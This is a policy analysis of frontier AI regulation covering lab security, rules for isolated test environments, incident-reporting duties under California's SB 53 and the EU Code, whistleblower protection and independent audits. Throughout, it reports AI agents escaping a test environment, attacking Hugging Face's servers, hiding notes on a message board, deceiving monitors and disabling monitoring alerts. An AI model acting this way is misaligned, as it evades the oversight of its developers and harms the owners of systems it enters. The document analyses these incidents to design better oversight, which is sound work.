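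The payment-card standard, which card companies impose by contract, is long and detailed. In September 2013, an assessor certified that the retailer Target met it. Within about three months, thieves had stolen roughly 40 million card numbers from the company. A US Senate staff report concluded that Target had apparently failed to respond to several automatic warnings, much as OpenAI's staff let a test continue after the June alert.

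Verizon, which investigated card breaches, said in 2015 that it had never found a breached company fully compliant at the time of the breach. This is weaker evidence for the card standard than it seems, because about four in five companies also failed Verizon's interim assessments, so few victims were likely to be compliant anyway. Since 2022 the standard has let companies replace most of the prescribed controls with their own, if they document them and an assessor tests that they achieve the stated objective. The EU Code works in much the same way.

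The law should specify what the duty covers for frontier developers, who is responsible, and a few undisputed basic measures, such as a register of model weights. Companies can choose the technology if they can prove that it works. Containment is particularly well suited to a rule based on outcomes, because a regulator can check whether a test machine reached a system it shouldn't have.

### Objections to strict security rules

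Security staff worry that a published framework will help attackers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that developers may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Illinois requires a developer that removes information to describe, as far as it safely can, what kind it removed and why, and to keep the original for five years. The developer's auditor sees the full version, though the developer can make the auditor read it on site and forbid notes. These rules address most of the concern, but a regulator holding the security plans of five developers could become a target itself, so its inspectors should read the most sensitive documents at the company.

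Fixed standards also go out of date. The grid rules require companies to check for new security patches for their more important systems at least every 35 days. That was sensible when people found the flaws, but it looks slow now that AI models find them by the thousand. Britain separates the parts that age quickly from the rest. Its voluntary code for AI security contains short provisions, and Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives non-exhaustive examples of ways to meet them. Officials can replace an example without revising the code. RAND's levels need similar updating, because defences that stop a criminal gang today may not stop one with a better model next year.

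#### The cost to research

Strong security slows research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect their top two security levels to involve isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Researchers who can't talk to each other will have fewer good ideas and may miss warnings. Even without strict compartmentalisation, OpenAI's leaders didn't know about the agents' message board in early July. A law that requires compartmentalisation should make an exception for safety alerts.

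On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, and longer if he wasn't satisfied by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He said no incident had prompted the decision. The announcement gives a rough idea of how much delay better security requires. A company of Anthropic's size can manage a six-week delay, especially if its competitors must meet the same security requirements.

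#### Defending against a state

Private companies may be unable to keep out a determined foreign government. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that SL5 requires measures only a government can provide, including facilities cut off from outside networks and help from counterintelligence services. It also argues that companies will spend too little anyway, because each extra layer of security costs more while much of the benefit goes to the public. The spending argument is persuasive, but the claim about facilities is less so. Companies that build data centres for tens of billions of dollars can presumably build isolated ones, though they can't run a counterintelligence service.

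Developers would have to start preparing soon. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) begins with buildings, hardware and staff capabilities, because a developer that wants the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 must plan these years ahead. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to develop what is still missing.

Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks China may already be stealing American weights, and suggests that Congress could make companies prevent this before they train more powerful models. If no company can meet that condition, the law would in effect ban training such models. Some legislators may want a ban, but they should vote on it openly. A more workable law would require something like SL3 now, make developers plan for the higher security levels, and commit the government to supplying what developers can't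 buy.

### Writing a rule on isolated test environments

The requirement "Test environments must be isolated" is ambiguous. One engineer may take it to mean no internet access, while another thinks it means no access to customer data, and a contractor may assume that isolation is the developer's job. The table restates the requirement as a duty that an inspector can enforce.

| Part | Requirement | What the inspector looks at |
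|---|---|---|
| Meaning | A model under test may connect only to systems on a written list, and the environment blocks everything else. | The list and the network settings |
| Owner | One named employee, who doesn't run the test, answers for the list and the block, even if a contractor supplies the environment. | Whether that person knows about the job |
| Check | Before the test, and after any change to the environment, someone who didn't build it confirms that the block works. Staff watch the traffic throughout and stop the test if the model makes an unlisted connection. | Dates of checks against dates of tests and changes |
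| Record | The developer keeps the check results, traffic logs and reasons for any restart for five years, where the model can't alter them. | A sample of tests, chosen from the computing logs |
| Notification | If the model gets into an outside system without permission, the developer tells that system's operator and the regulator by the legal deadline, whether or not it has found damage. | Logs compared with notices sent |

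The check before testing would probably have caught Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular. OpenAI staff would have had to stop the test when they first saw agents reach the internet in May.

The notification duty is deliberately narrower than the duty to stop. A model that loads a public web page it shouldn't have seen has broken containment, and staff need to find out how. But if operators received a notice for every such page, they would soon ignore the notices, including any about a stolen password.

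Isolation doesn't work for every test. An agent that researches medical spending may need the open web, and a list of allowed connections that includes the whole web wouldn't contain the agent. The UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* has a more suitable rule for such cases, which is that developers should give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems and assess the risk of granting them. An agent might be allowed to read public pages but not to log in, submit forms or run code on other people's machines. The owner would have to write down those limits before the test, and the monitor would have to watch for breaches of them as well as for unlisted connections.

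## Requiring disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection

A developer that monitors its models and keeps the logs will learn about failures that nobody outside the company can see. A legislature can require the developer to publish that information, require it to report confidentially to the government, or protect employees who disclose it. In the 2026 failures, a published procedure might have shown that OpenAI hadn't settled who could halt a test. Officials could have learned of the Medicare breach weeks earlier from an incident report. With legal protection, an employee who saw the agents' message board in May could have told someone with the power to act.

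### What developers must publish

Besides a frontier AI framework, SB 53 requires a transparency report whenever a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, every frontier developer must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their framework.

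These reports help customers and researchers compare models, but developers don't have to publish one for a model that stays inside the company. A developer "deploys" a model only by making it available to a third party, and giving an outside tester access doesn't count. One of the models in the Hugging Face breach was an internal prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* (2026). OpenAI could have used it for years without having to publish a report on it.

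Publication works best when outsiders can compare a developer's promises with what they can observe. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI hadn't put in place the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. OpenAI answered that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, and called its own wording ambiguous. The public framework made the accusation possible, but its unclear wording made the dispute hard to settle. Even a clear framework wouldn't have shown outsiders whether staff followed it.

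### What developers must tell the government

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. This is the only regular report under the law that covers models before release. Officials could notice, for example, that a company has described its coding agents in three consecutive summaries without mentioning its research agents. But they see only what the developer thought to assess. OpenAI paid less attention to its research agents before July, and its summaries may well have done the same.

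Incident reports are supposed to fill in what the summaries miss. The deadlines vary a lot.

| Regime | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York and Illinois | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |

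In California, developers send the 24-hour report to whichever authority is appropriate for the danger, such as the police, and the 15-day report to the emergency office. Companies that sign the EU Code also promise updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The Code allows twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack. An attack can spread to other victims within hours, and it can take a while to establish that a model contributed to someone's death. Tiered deadlines are therefore probably better than a single one, as long as the first report can be short and incomplete.

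The event that starts the clock matters as much as the deadline. California's clock starts when the developer "discovers" an incident, and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* advises company lawyers to define that word themselves because the statute doesn't. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. If that counts as discovery, and if the law covered the breach at all, the 15 days ran out on 27 August at the latest. If discovery means the day the company finishes its inquiries, OpenAI's email of 10 September could have been early. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 handled this better, because its 72 hours could start as soon as a developer learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred.

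Whatever the deadline, a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and a confidential report to the state doesn't warn the victims of an incident. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and doesn't require developers to notify the people whose systems their models entered.

### What employees may disclose

Employees can reveal problems that their managers ignored or never heard about. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or contractually silencing a "covered employee" who reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. If the company retaliates, the employee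 can ask a court for a quick order to stop it. If the employee proves that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

Suppose an engineer on call on 27 June had disagreed with the advice to let OpenAI's test continue. She would have counted as a covered employee only if her job included assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. (The whistleblower chapter defines these a little more broadly than the reporting chapter, also including thefts of model weights that damage property.) She would have struggled to show a specific danger on that scale from one unexplained alert. She could have shown a violation much more easily if the company's framework had said, for instance, that staff must stop a test after any such alert. A vague framework therefore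 weakens employees' protection as well as inspectors' ability to enforce the rules.

She could also have used the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires of large developers. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the disclosure and share disclosures with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. That schedule suits a complaint about a badly written risk assessment, but directors might not have read her disclosure until September, two months after the breach. A legislature should require the channel to deliver urgent warnings to the board committee within a day or two.

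The statute mentions only employees. Staff at a contractor such as Irregular, which supplied Anthropic's test environments, would probably have to rely on other laws, although they may be the first to notice a fault. The EU's whistleblower directive also protects contractors' staff, and since August 2026 it has covered reports of AI Act violations. It can protect people who go public if the authorities don't act or the danger is imminent.

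Connecticut adopted provisions on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers in 2026, although it has no frontier AI law like those of California, New York and Illinois. A state can therefore protect whistleblowers without also requiring disclosure and incident reports from developers. But employees can't disclose incidents that nobody has noticed, and Anthropic's went unnoticed within the company for months.

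### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable

The July breach is the obvious test of California's duty to report a "critical safety incident". All four clauses of the statute's definition require a frontier model. OpenAI's two models very likely exceed the compute threshold for one, but outsiders can't confirm this without the company's training figures.

**Model weights.** The first clause covers accessing, modifying or removing a frontier model's weights without authorisation, if this results in death or bodily injury. The agents took credentials and four private code repositories. There is no public report that they took a frontier model's weights or that anyone was hurt, so this clause doesn't apply.

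**Catastrophic harm.** The second covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk." The agents' conduct fits the definition of such a risk, which includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, but the scale doesn't. The definition requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A prosecutor could argue that any harm counts if it came from an event that might have reached that scale. The more natural reading is that a catastrophic risk materialises only when the catastrophe happens, and the breach was nowhere near a catastrophe.

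The third clause covers loss of control of a frontier model, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. There is little doubt that the breach meets the first condition, but without an injury the clause still doesn't apply. After the breach, OpenAI wrote that capable agents can now "work around technical controls" and take dangerous actions no human directed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

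**Deception.** The fourth is the only real possibility. It requires that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, that it did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and that the way it did so demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The middle part probably favours reporting. The agents were in an evaluation, but OpenAI designed it to measure attacks on software, not attempts to fool OpenAI.

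The other two depend on disputed facts. Finding an unknown flaw in a server and escaping through it defeats a control but doesn't necessarily deceive anyone. The notes on the message board look more like concealment, but investigators would have to show that the agents were hiding them and hadn't just found a convenient place to write. California alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", as quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That allegation concerns the models generally, and no court has tested it. To show increased risk, the state could cite the hundreds of agents that cooperated in an attack lasting two and a half days. OpenAI could reply that the agents had a limited aim. It has said they went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal,"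 as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports.

On the public evidence, OpenAI probably didn't have to report the best-known AI safety failure of the year to California. If the fourth clause did apply, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI discovered the incident. OpenAI says that on 20 July it connected its own alert to Hugging Face's announcement, which would give it until 4 August. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of ignoring or missing signs of escape in the preceding weeks. Those signs might mean an earlier deadline for reporting the escape, though not for reporting the attack, which began on 11 July.

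A later disclosure fits the fourth clause better. According to the Associated Press article, California's complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Those agents weren't in a test designed to elicit deception, but the state would still have to show that they used deception and that catastrophic risk rose materially.

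#### The same breach under the EU Code

OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. Agents that ran code on 41 production servers and took full control of a machine seem to meet that description, even if no one was injured. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, the first report was due by 25 July.

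OpenAI could argue otherwise in two ways. First, the AI Act itself defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. OpenAI could say that a few stolen repositories and some cleanup don't amount to serious harm to property. The answer would depend on Hugging Face's losses and on whether the repositories contained personal data, neither of which is public. Second, OpenAI could argue that the Act doesn't cover an unreleased prototype. That argument is weaker, because the Code's reporting commitment covers a model's whole life, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes only one of the two models as unreleased.

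So the breach was probably reportable under EU law, but probably not under the law of California, where OpenAI is based.

#### A better definition

On 22 August, OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap by having SB 53 require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* calls this a surprising reversal. Diario TI is more cautious because OpenAI's 2025 letter to the governor complained about fragmented state regulation without naming the bill. The proposal also suits OpenAI's defence, since it implies that the present law didn't cover what happened. Random Lengths News reported in November that the governor's expert group had also recommended wider incident reporting.

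A legislature could add this clause to the existing four:

A critical safety incident includes any case where a frontier developer's model enters another person's computer system without permission, or disables or misleads the developer's monitoring outside a test designed to produce that behaviour. These cases count whether or not anyone has suffered harm.

The Hugging Face, Medicare and Anthropic cases would all have met it, and an engineer could usually tell from the logs whether a case did. The clause doesn't require anyone to estimate, during an emergency, how likely a catastrophe is.

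### SB 53's first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The large developers have frameworks, but that is weak evidence of the law's effect, because legislators noted in the bill that the major companies were already publishing them voluntarily. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A company that does this can put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary document, where the state may not be able to enforce them. Anthropic's pledge to pause, which it dropped in February, was in its voluntary policy.

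The number of incident reports is not yet public. Early in the year the emergency office had no official reporting system and gave contact details instead, Mondaq noted. Developers and members of the public can now file confidentially through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which gives no count of reports. The office's yearly reports to the legislature begin in January 2027 and will contain only anonymised totals for the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General's yearly reports on employee disclosures start at the same time and have the same limits. Legislators may therefore not learn whether the Hugging Face breach is among the incidents reviewed.

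Apart from the Midas Project's accusation, the legal disputes of the first year have mostly relied on older laws. California's justice department opened a formal investigation of the breach and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). When Attorney General Bonta sued in November, he alleged unfair competition and public nuisance, claims that don't depend on SB 53's definition of an incident.

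A few days earlier, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, also for unfair competition, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They couldn't seek SB 53's penalties, because only the Attorney General can. No court has ruled on either case.

The 80 incidents in Bonta's complaint show how little the reporting duty covers. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), which explains that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Under the third clause, OpenAI had to report a loss of control only if it killed or injured someone. The state has also had trouble getting details. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with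 "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and is cooperating.

One year is too short to call SB 53 a failure, and the confidential reports may be better than the public record suggests. But its supporters defend it as a way to produce evidence for later rules, and most of what the public learned in 2026 came from victims, journalists, outside researchers and the companies' own announcements. The lawmakers who wrote the three state laws seem to have recognized the laws' limits. In September they asked the companies to negotiate a joint framework for pacing development, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

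### Objections to disclosure duties

Companies worry most about trade secrets. SB 53 already lets them redact published documents, on much the same terms as Illinois law, but it gives the emergency office no express right to read the unredacted versions. A legislature could give officials that right when they visit the company. Companies would then have little reason to redact more than what would help a rival or an attacker.

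#### Boilerplate

The opposite worry is that companies will publish vague documents, because SB 53 sets no particular standards for them. A California State Assembly analysis pointed this out before the bill passed.

The Carnegie group that includes Ziosi considers the level of detail in frameworks one of the early choices that will shape California's oversight for years. A framework is reasonably detailed if an outsider who knew the facts could tell that the company had broken its promise. For example, "The on-call lead must stop a test within 30 minutes of an unexplained severe alert" meets that standard without a network diagram.

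The state could also ask every large developer the same standard questions, requiring each to publish every quarter how many tests it ran with the usual safeguards off, how many severe alerts it received and how many runs staff stopped. Companies can't easily answer such questions with boilerplate, and requiring them to publish numbers about their own operations carries less First Amendment risk than requiring opinions about catastrophe. Readers would need to interpret the figures carefully, since a high count of stopped runs may be a good sign.

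#### An incentive not to look

This is the most serious objection. A developer that never searches its records for incidents already looks better than one that does, and a duty to report incidents once the developer discovers them adds to that advantage.

A duty to search for incidents removes most of the incentive not to look for them. Developers could have to review the logs of every high-risk test within a set time and sample the rest, and the reporting deadline could run from when a careful company would have noticed the incident. Leniency for prompt reporting also helps. American pilots who report an unintentional mistake to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though not for crimes or accidents. Pilots have filed well over a million reports since 1976. The comparison is imperfect because a pilot risks a licence, while a developer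 also risks lawsuits and its reputation. A legislature could still reduce the penalty for a breach that the developer found and reported promptly, and reserve the heaviest penalties for concealment.

#### Too many minor reports

Wider definitions and shorter deadlines will produce more reports, some of them trivial. In 2018, when Europe's data protection law took effect, the Dutch regulator received almost 21,000 notices of data breaches. Most were about personal data that went to the wrong person. A regulator that receives so many notices will read few of them closely.

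Frontier developers are a much smaller group, and a few trained people can manage even 80 reports from one company. The office still needs a system for sorting reports by urgency. The Carnegie group lists this among the choices California has to make early.

Officials could sort most incident reports by asking whether a model entered a system without permission and whether the weakness it used is still open. A developer can usually answer both questions on the first day. If both answers are yes, a specialist should call the developer that day and make sure the system's owner knows. Incidents in which an agent only loaded a public page it shouldn't have seen can go into a monthly log. Officials should still read the log, because the same small escape at three developers that share a contractor would point to a faulty test environment, which no single developer could detect from its own records.

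## Checking compliance through independent audits

A regulator that reads a developer's framework and incident reports is still relying mostly on the developer's own description of its controls. In an independent audit, someone with no stake in the result checks whether those controls exist and work. Companies have paid for audits of their accounts for well over a century, but audits of AI controls are new. The designs that lawmakers and companies proposed in 2026 differ on who picks the auditor, what the auditor checks and who reads the findings.

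A model tester might check whether a new model can break into a hospital's network. Someone auditing the developer's controls would check whether it ran that test on the version it released, who saw the result and whether anyone acted on it. The audit doesn't measure how dangerous the model is, since a developer can keep a very dangerous model behind excellent controls or release a harmless one without testing it.

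### One control from start to finish

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that staff will pause an activity within 30 minutes of a severe alert unless they establish that the alert is false. OpenAI adopted a similar rule after the Hugging Face breach.

The auditor first sets the scope, meaning the activities and dates the audit covers. Here she includes every severe alert in 2028, from both research and product teams. She then needs criteria, the standards she will judge the company by. Most of them come from the framework, but it doesn't define "establish". Before any testing, she and the company agree in writing that the word requires a named person to have recorded a reason and some evidence for it.

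The auditor then asks for access to the monitoring system's logs and for interviews with on-call staff without their managers. If she worked only from the company's incident tickets, she would miss any alert that never got one. The logs show 240 severe alerts and the ticket system shows 228, so nobody opened a ticket for 12 of them.

The auditor picks 60 of the 240 alerts at random. If staff mishandle 5 percent of alerts, a sample of 60 has about a 5 percent chance of containing no mistakes, compared with about 36 percent for a sample of 20. She finds that staff closed 41 alerts as false alarms, in time and with evidence. For another 13, they paused the activity in time. In the remaining six cases, they did neither.

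Staff missed six of the 19 alerts that called for a pause, nearly a third. The company will probably point out that staff followed the rule for 54 of 60 alerts, or 90 percent, but that figure includes 41 alerts that never called for a pause. Three of the six missed alerts had no ticket. The other three came at night, when, according to the interviews, nobody on shift had permission to stop a research run. Auditors distinguish between a control that staff fail to carry out and one with a faulty design, and the night misses point to a faulty design because the staff on shift could not have complied.

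The auditor then gives an opinion. In financial auditing, a material weakness is a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a serious error going unnoticed, and one is enough to stop an auditor from calling a company's controls effective. By a similar standard this control fails, since an agent could attack another company all night. Her finding might read:

> In 6 of 60 sampled alerts, staff neither paused the activity nor confirmed that the alert was a false alarm within 30 minutes. Three of those alerts never reached the on-call team. In the other three, the staff on duty lacked permission to stop research runs.

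Remediation is the last step. The company gives the night shift permission and repairs the link between the monitoring and ticket systems, but the finding stays open until the auditor returns, takes a new sample and runs a drill at night.

Independent audits take place after the event, so auditors who review a developer at the end of the year can explain why staff ignored an alert in June but can't prevent a breach that happened in July.

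### Who hires the auditor and who reads the report

From January 2028, Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor's report must assess whether the senior people responsible for internal controls have real power. It must also name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

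The clause has two gaps. First, it requires an audit only of the section on frameworks, transparency reports and related statements. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so an auditor could check the developer's written procedure for handling incidents without having to check whether the developer reported any. Second, the developer has to send the state only a redacted copy of the audit report. The Attorney General can ask for access, but the statute allows redactions there too, so the officials who enforce the law may not be able to read the most important pages.

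California's AB 1405 and SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire one. From 2029, anyone who audits the AI controls needed to comply with state law must register. Mondaq reports that registered auditors may not review their own earlier work. They also can't assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the past 12 months. Illinois has no such explicit rules. An auditor who examines a San Francisco developer under Illinois law may well have to register in California, because many of the same controls are used to comply with both states' laws.

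SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organisation (IVO), which must show the state that it can assess the risks of AI models. An IVO must report to the state every year on its methods and funding, but not on its findings about any client.

The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would make the largest developers pay for an annual audit. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a fuller system in the sponsors' earlier draft, from June 2026. Under that draft, a federal center would license independent verification organizations (IVOs). Twice a year, each large developer would retain an IVO to check whether it had obeyed the law and whether its framework, governance and safeguards were adequate. The center would receive the results and could refer a case to the Attorney General. Once Representative Trahan releases the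 text of her revised bill, lawmakers should check whether it includes the judgment on adequacy, which matters more than the number of audits a year.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the pledge, and OpenAI reached its agreement with four outside evaluators in November. An evaluator inside the company can ask why a test restarted while the test is still running. But no law sets the terms, so each company decides whom to admit and can end the arrangement.

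Evaluators who work with a team every day may also start to see things its way. American bank regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks, and a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by David Beim, found that some had become too deferential. One person told the reviewers that this took about three weeks. Rotating evaluators between companies would help. California may make embedding mandatory, since Mondaq reports that an executive order of 18 September asked for advice on placing independent verification organizations (IVOs) inside frontier laboratories.

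| Design | Who chooses and pays | Standard | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer, every year | The Act's section on frameworks and transparency, including the duty to follow its own framework | The public and the state, with redactions |
| California | The developer, if it wants an audit | State law, using the auditor's own methods | Mainly the developer |
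| Federal draft of June 2026 | The developer, from licensed bodies, twice a year | The law, plus the adequacy of the safeguards | A federal center, while the public gets combined findings |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer decides whom to admit; no law settles who pays | Whatever the two sides agree | Whoever the agreement allows |

### Licensed private regulators

California's IVOs are a scaled-down version of a much bolder plan, which Hadfield (2026) describes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* and developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. She argues that governments can't write technical rules for AI fast enough, and that leaving the rules to the companies lets them decide how much risk the public should bear. Under the plan, the government would set an outcome, such as that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon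 than existing tools do. Competing private regulators would turn that outcome into tests and procedures. Every developer would have to sign up with one of these regulators, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve the outcome.

The nearest existing example is FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. But FINRA has no competitors, and Hadfield wants competition because there is no settled science of how to evaluate AI. She hopes private regulators would invest in creating one. She accepts that they would be tempted to go easy on their customers, and says the plan depends entirely on the government's ability to supervise them.

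That is a serious weakness when the outcome is a rare catastrophe, because a private regulator could regulate biological weapons risks poorly for ten years without anything going wrong.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version of the scheme, with protection from some lawsuits as the reward. A licensed private body would certify a developer and audit it once a year. Nobody could then sue the developer for injuries caused by customers who misused its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would not cover a model that escaped from the developer's own tests, so it wouldn't have helped OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach.

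Ball expected critics to object that developers would choose the most lenient private regulator. His answer is that the government could revoke that regulator's licence, and all its clients would lose their protection at once. The threat is powerful but may be too drastic to use. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four big accounting firms remained. Three years later, federal prosecutors settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters instead of putting it on trial, partly because they feared losing another firm. With a handful of developers and perhaps two or three private regulators, officials would face the same problem.

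SB 813, sponsored by Fathom, where Ball had been a fellow, started out close to Ball's plan. In the early version, the state's Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify models, and certification would have been a defence against lawsuits for injury and property damage. Legislators weakened this to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and later removed the presumption. The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit that follows the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

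The law therefore neither compels developers to participate, as Hadfield's proposal would, nor rewards them for it, as Ball's would. An audit might persuade a jury that a developer was careful, but a report describing a weakness the developer never fixed would help the other side. A cautious company lawyer could reasonably advise against commissioning an audit, so most of the demand for California's new auditors may come from Illinois.

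### What Sarbanes-Oxley showed

The main precedent for auditing internal controls is Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Each year, the managers of a listed company must assess whether its controls over financial reporting work and publish their conclusion. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. Managers therefore have to commit to a specific claim that the auditor can check. Illinois requires the lead auditor's signature but no such assessment from the developer's executives. Adding that requirement would cost developers little.

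Costs were much higher than officials expected. The SEC had estimated that the managers' part would cost each company about $91,000 a year, not counting auditors' fees. Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, surveyed 217 companies with average revenue of about $5 billion and put the average first-year total at $4.36 million. In 2007 regulators let auditors concentrate on the riskiest controls, and an SEC study two years later found that the average annual cost had fallen from $2.87 million to $2.33 million. A cost of $4.36 million would be just under 1 percent of revenue for a developer at Illinois's $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for Google.

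Section 404 was a heavier burden for small companies. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that the smallest companies complying with it typically paid $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while the largest paid 13 cents. Peter Iliev (2010) compared companies just above and just below a size threshold in the rules. He found that compliance roughly doubled small companies' audit fees and lowered their market value, although it also led them to report earnings more cautiously. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from having to obtain the auditor's opinion.

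Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) estimated that the exemption saved companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some exempt companies failed to disclose weak controls, and the researchers estimated that leaving such problems unfixed reduced earnings by $719 million. The second figure depends heavily on modelling, but it is a reason to doubt that managers' reports are enough on their own.

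Outside audits also missed many control weaknesses. Sarah Rice and David Weber (2012) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls. Only about a third had disclosed the weakness while the accounts were wrong. The sample contains only companies whose accounts went wrong, so it can't show how many errors the audits prevented. Still, regulators should not treat a clean opinion on a frontier developer's controls as strong evidence that the controls work.

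#### Where the comparison fails

Accountants had settled standards long before 2002. They had detailed rules for recording revenue and debts, a widely used description of good internal controls from 1992, and the dollar as a measure of how serious an error was. Frontier AI has much less. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* calls a voluntary framework from the federal standards agency NIST the only generally recognised one for managing AI risk, and NIST was still revising it in October 2026. (The group gave lawmakers advice on the Illinois and California bills.)

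Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accounting. Those standards cover how to gather evidence and stay independent. They don't help an auditor decide whether a test environment is secure enough, so the auditor has to rely on the framework the client wrote.

Researchers could study the effects of financial audits by looking at which of thousands of listed companies had to correct their accounts. With half a dozen AI developers, there may never be enough cases to measure what AI audits achieve. Financial audits are a much closer comparison when the audit covers organisational controls. Checking whether a deployment officer approved a run is very similar to checking whether a manager approved a payment, and an auditor can do both without new science.

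### How audits go wrong

A long-standing problem with audits is that auditors can depend financially on their clients. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. AI auditors could be even more dependent because they may have few clients. A firm with five clients of equal size would lose a fifth of its business if one left. Some big accounting firms also have commercial ties to AI developers. PwC became a reseller of OpenAI's business version of ChatGPT in 2024, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would give about 470,000 staff access to Anthropic's Claude.

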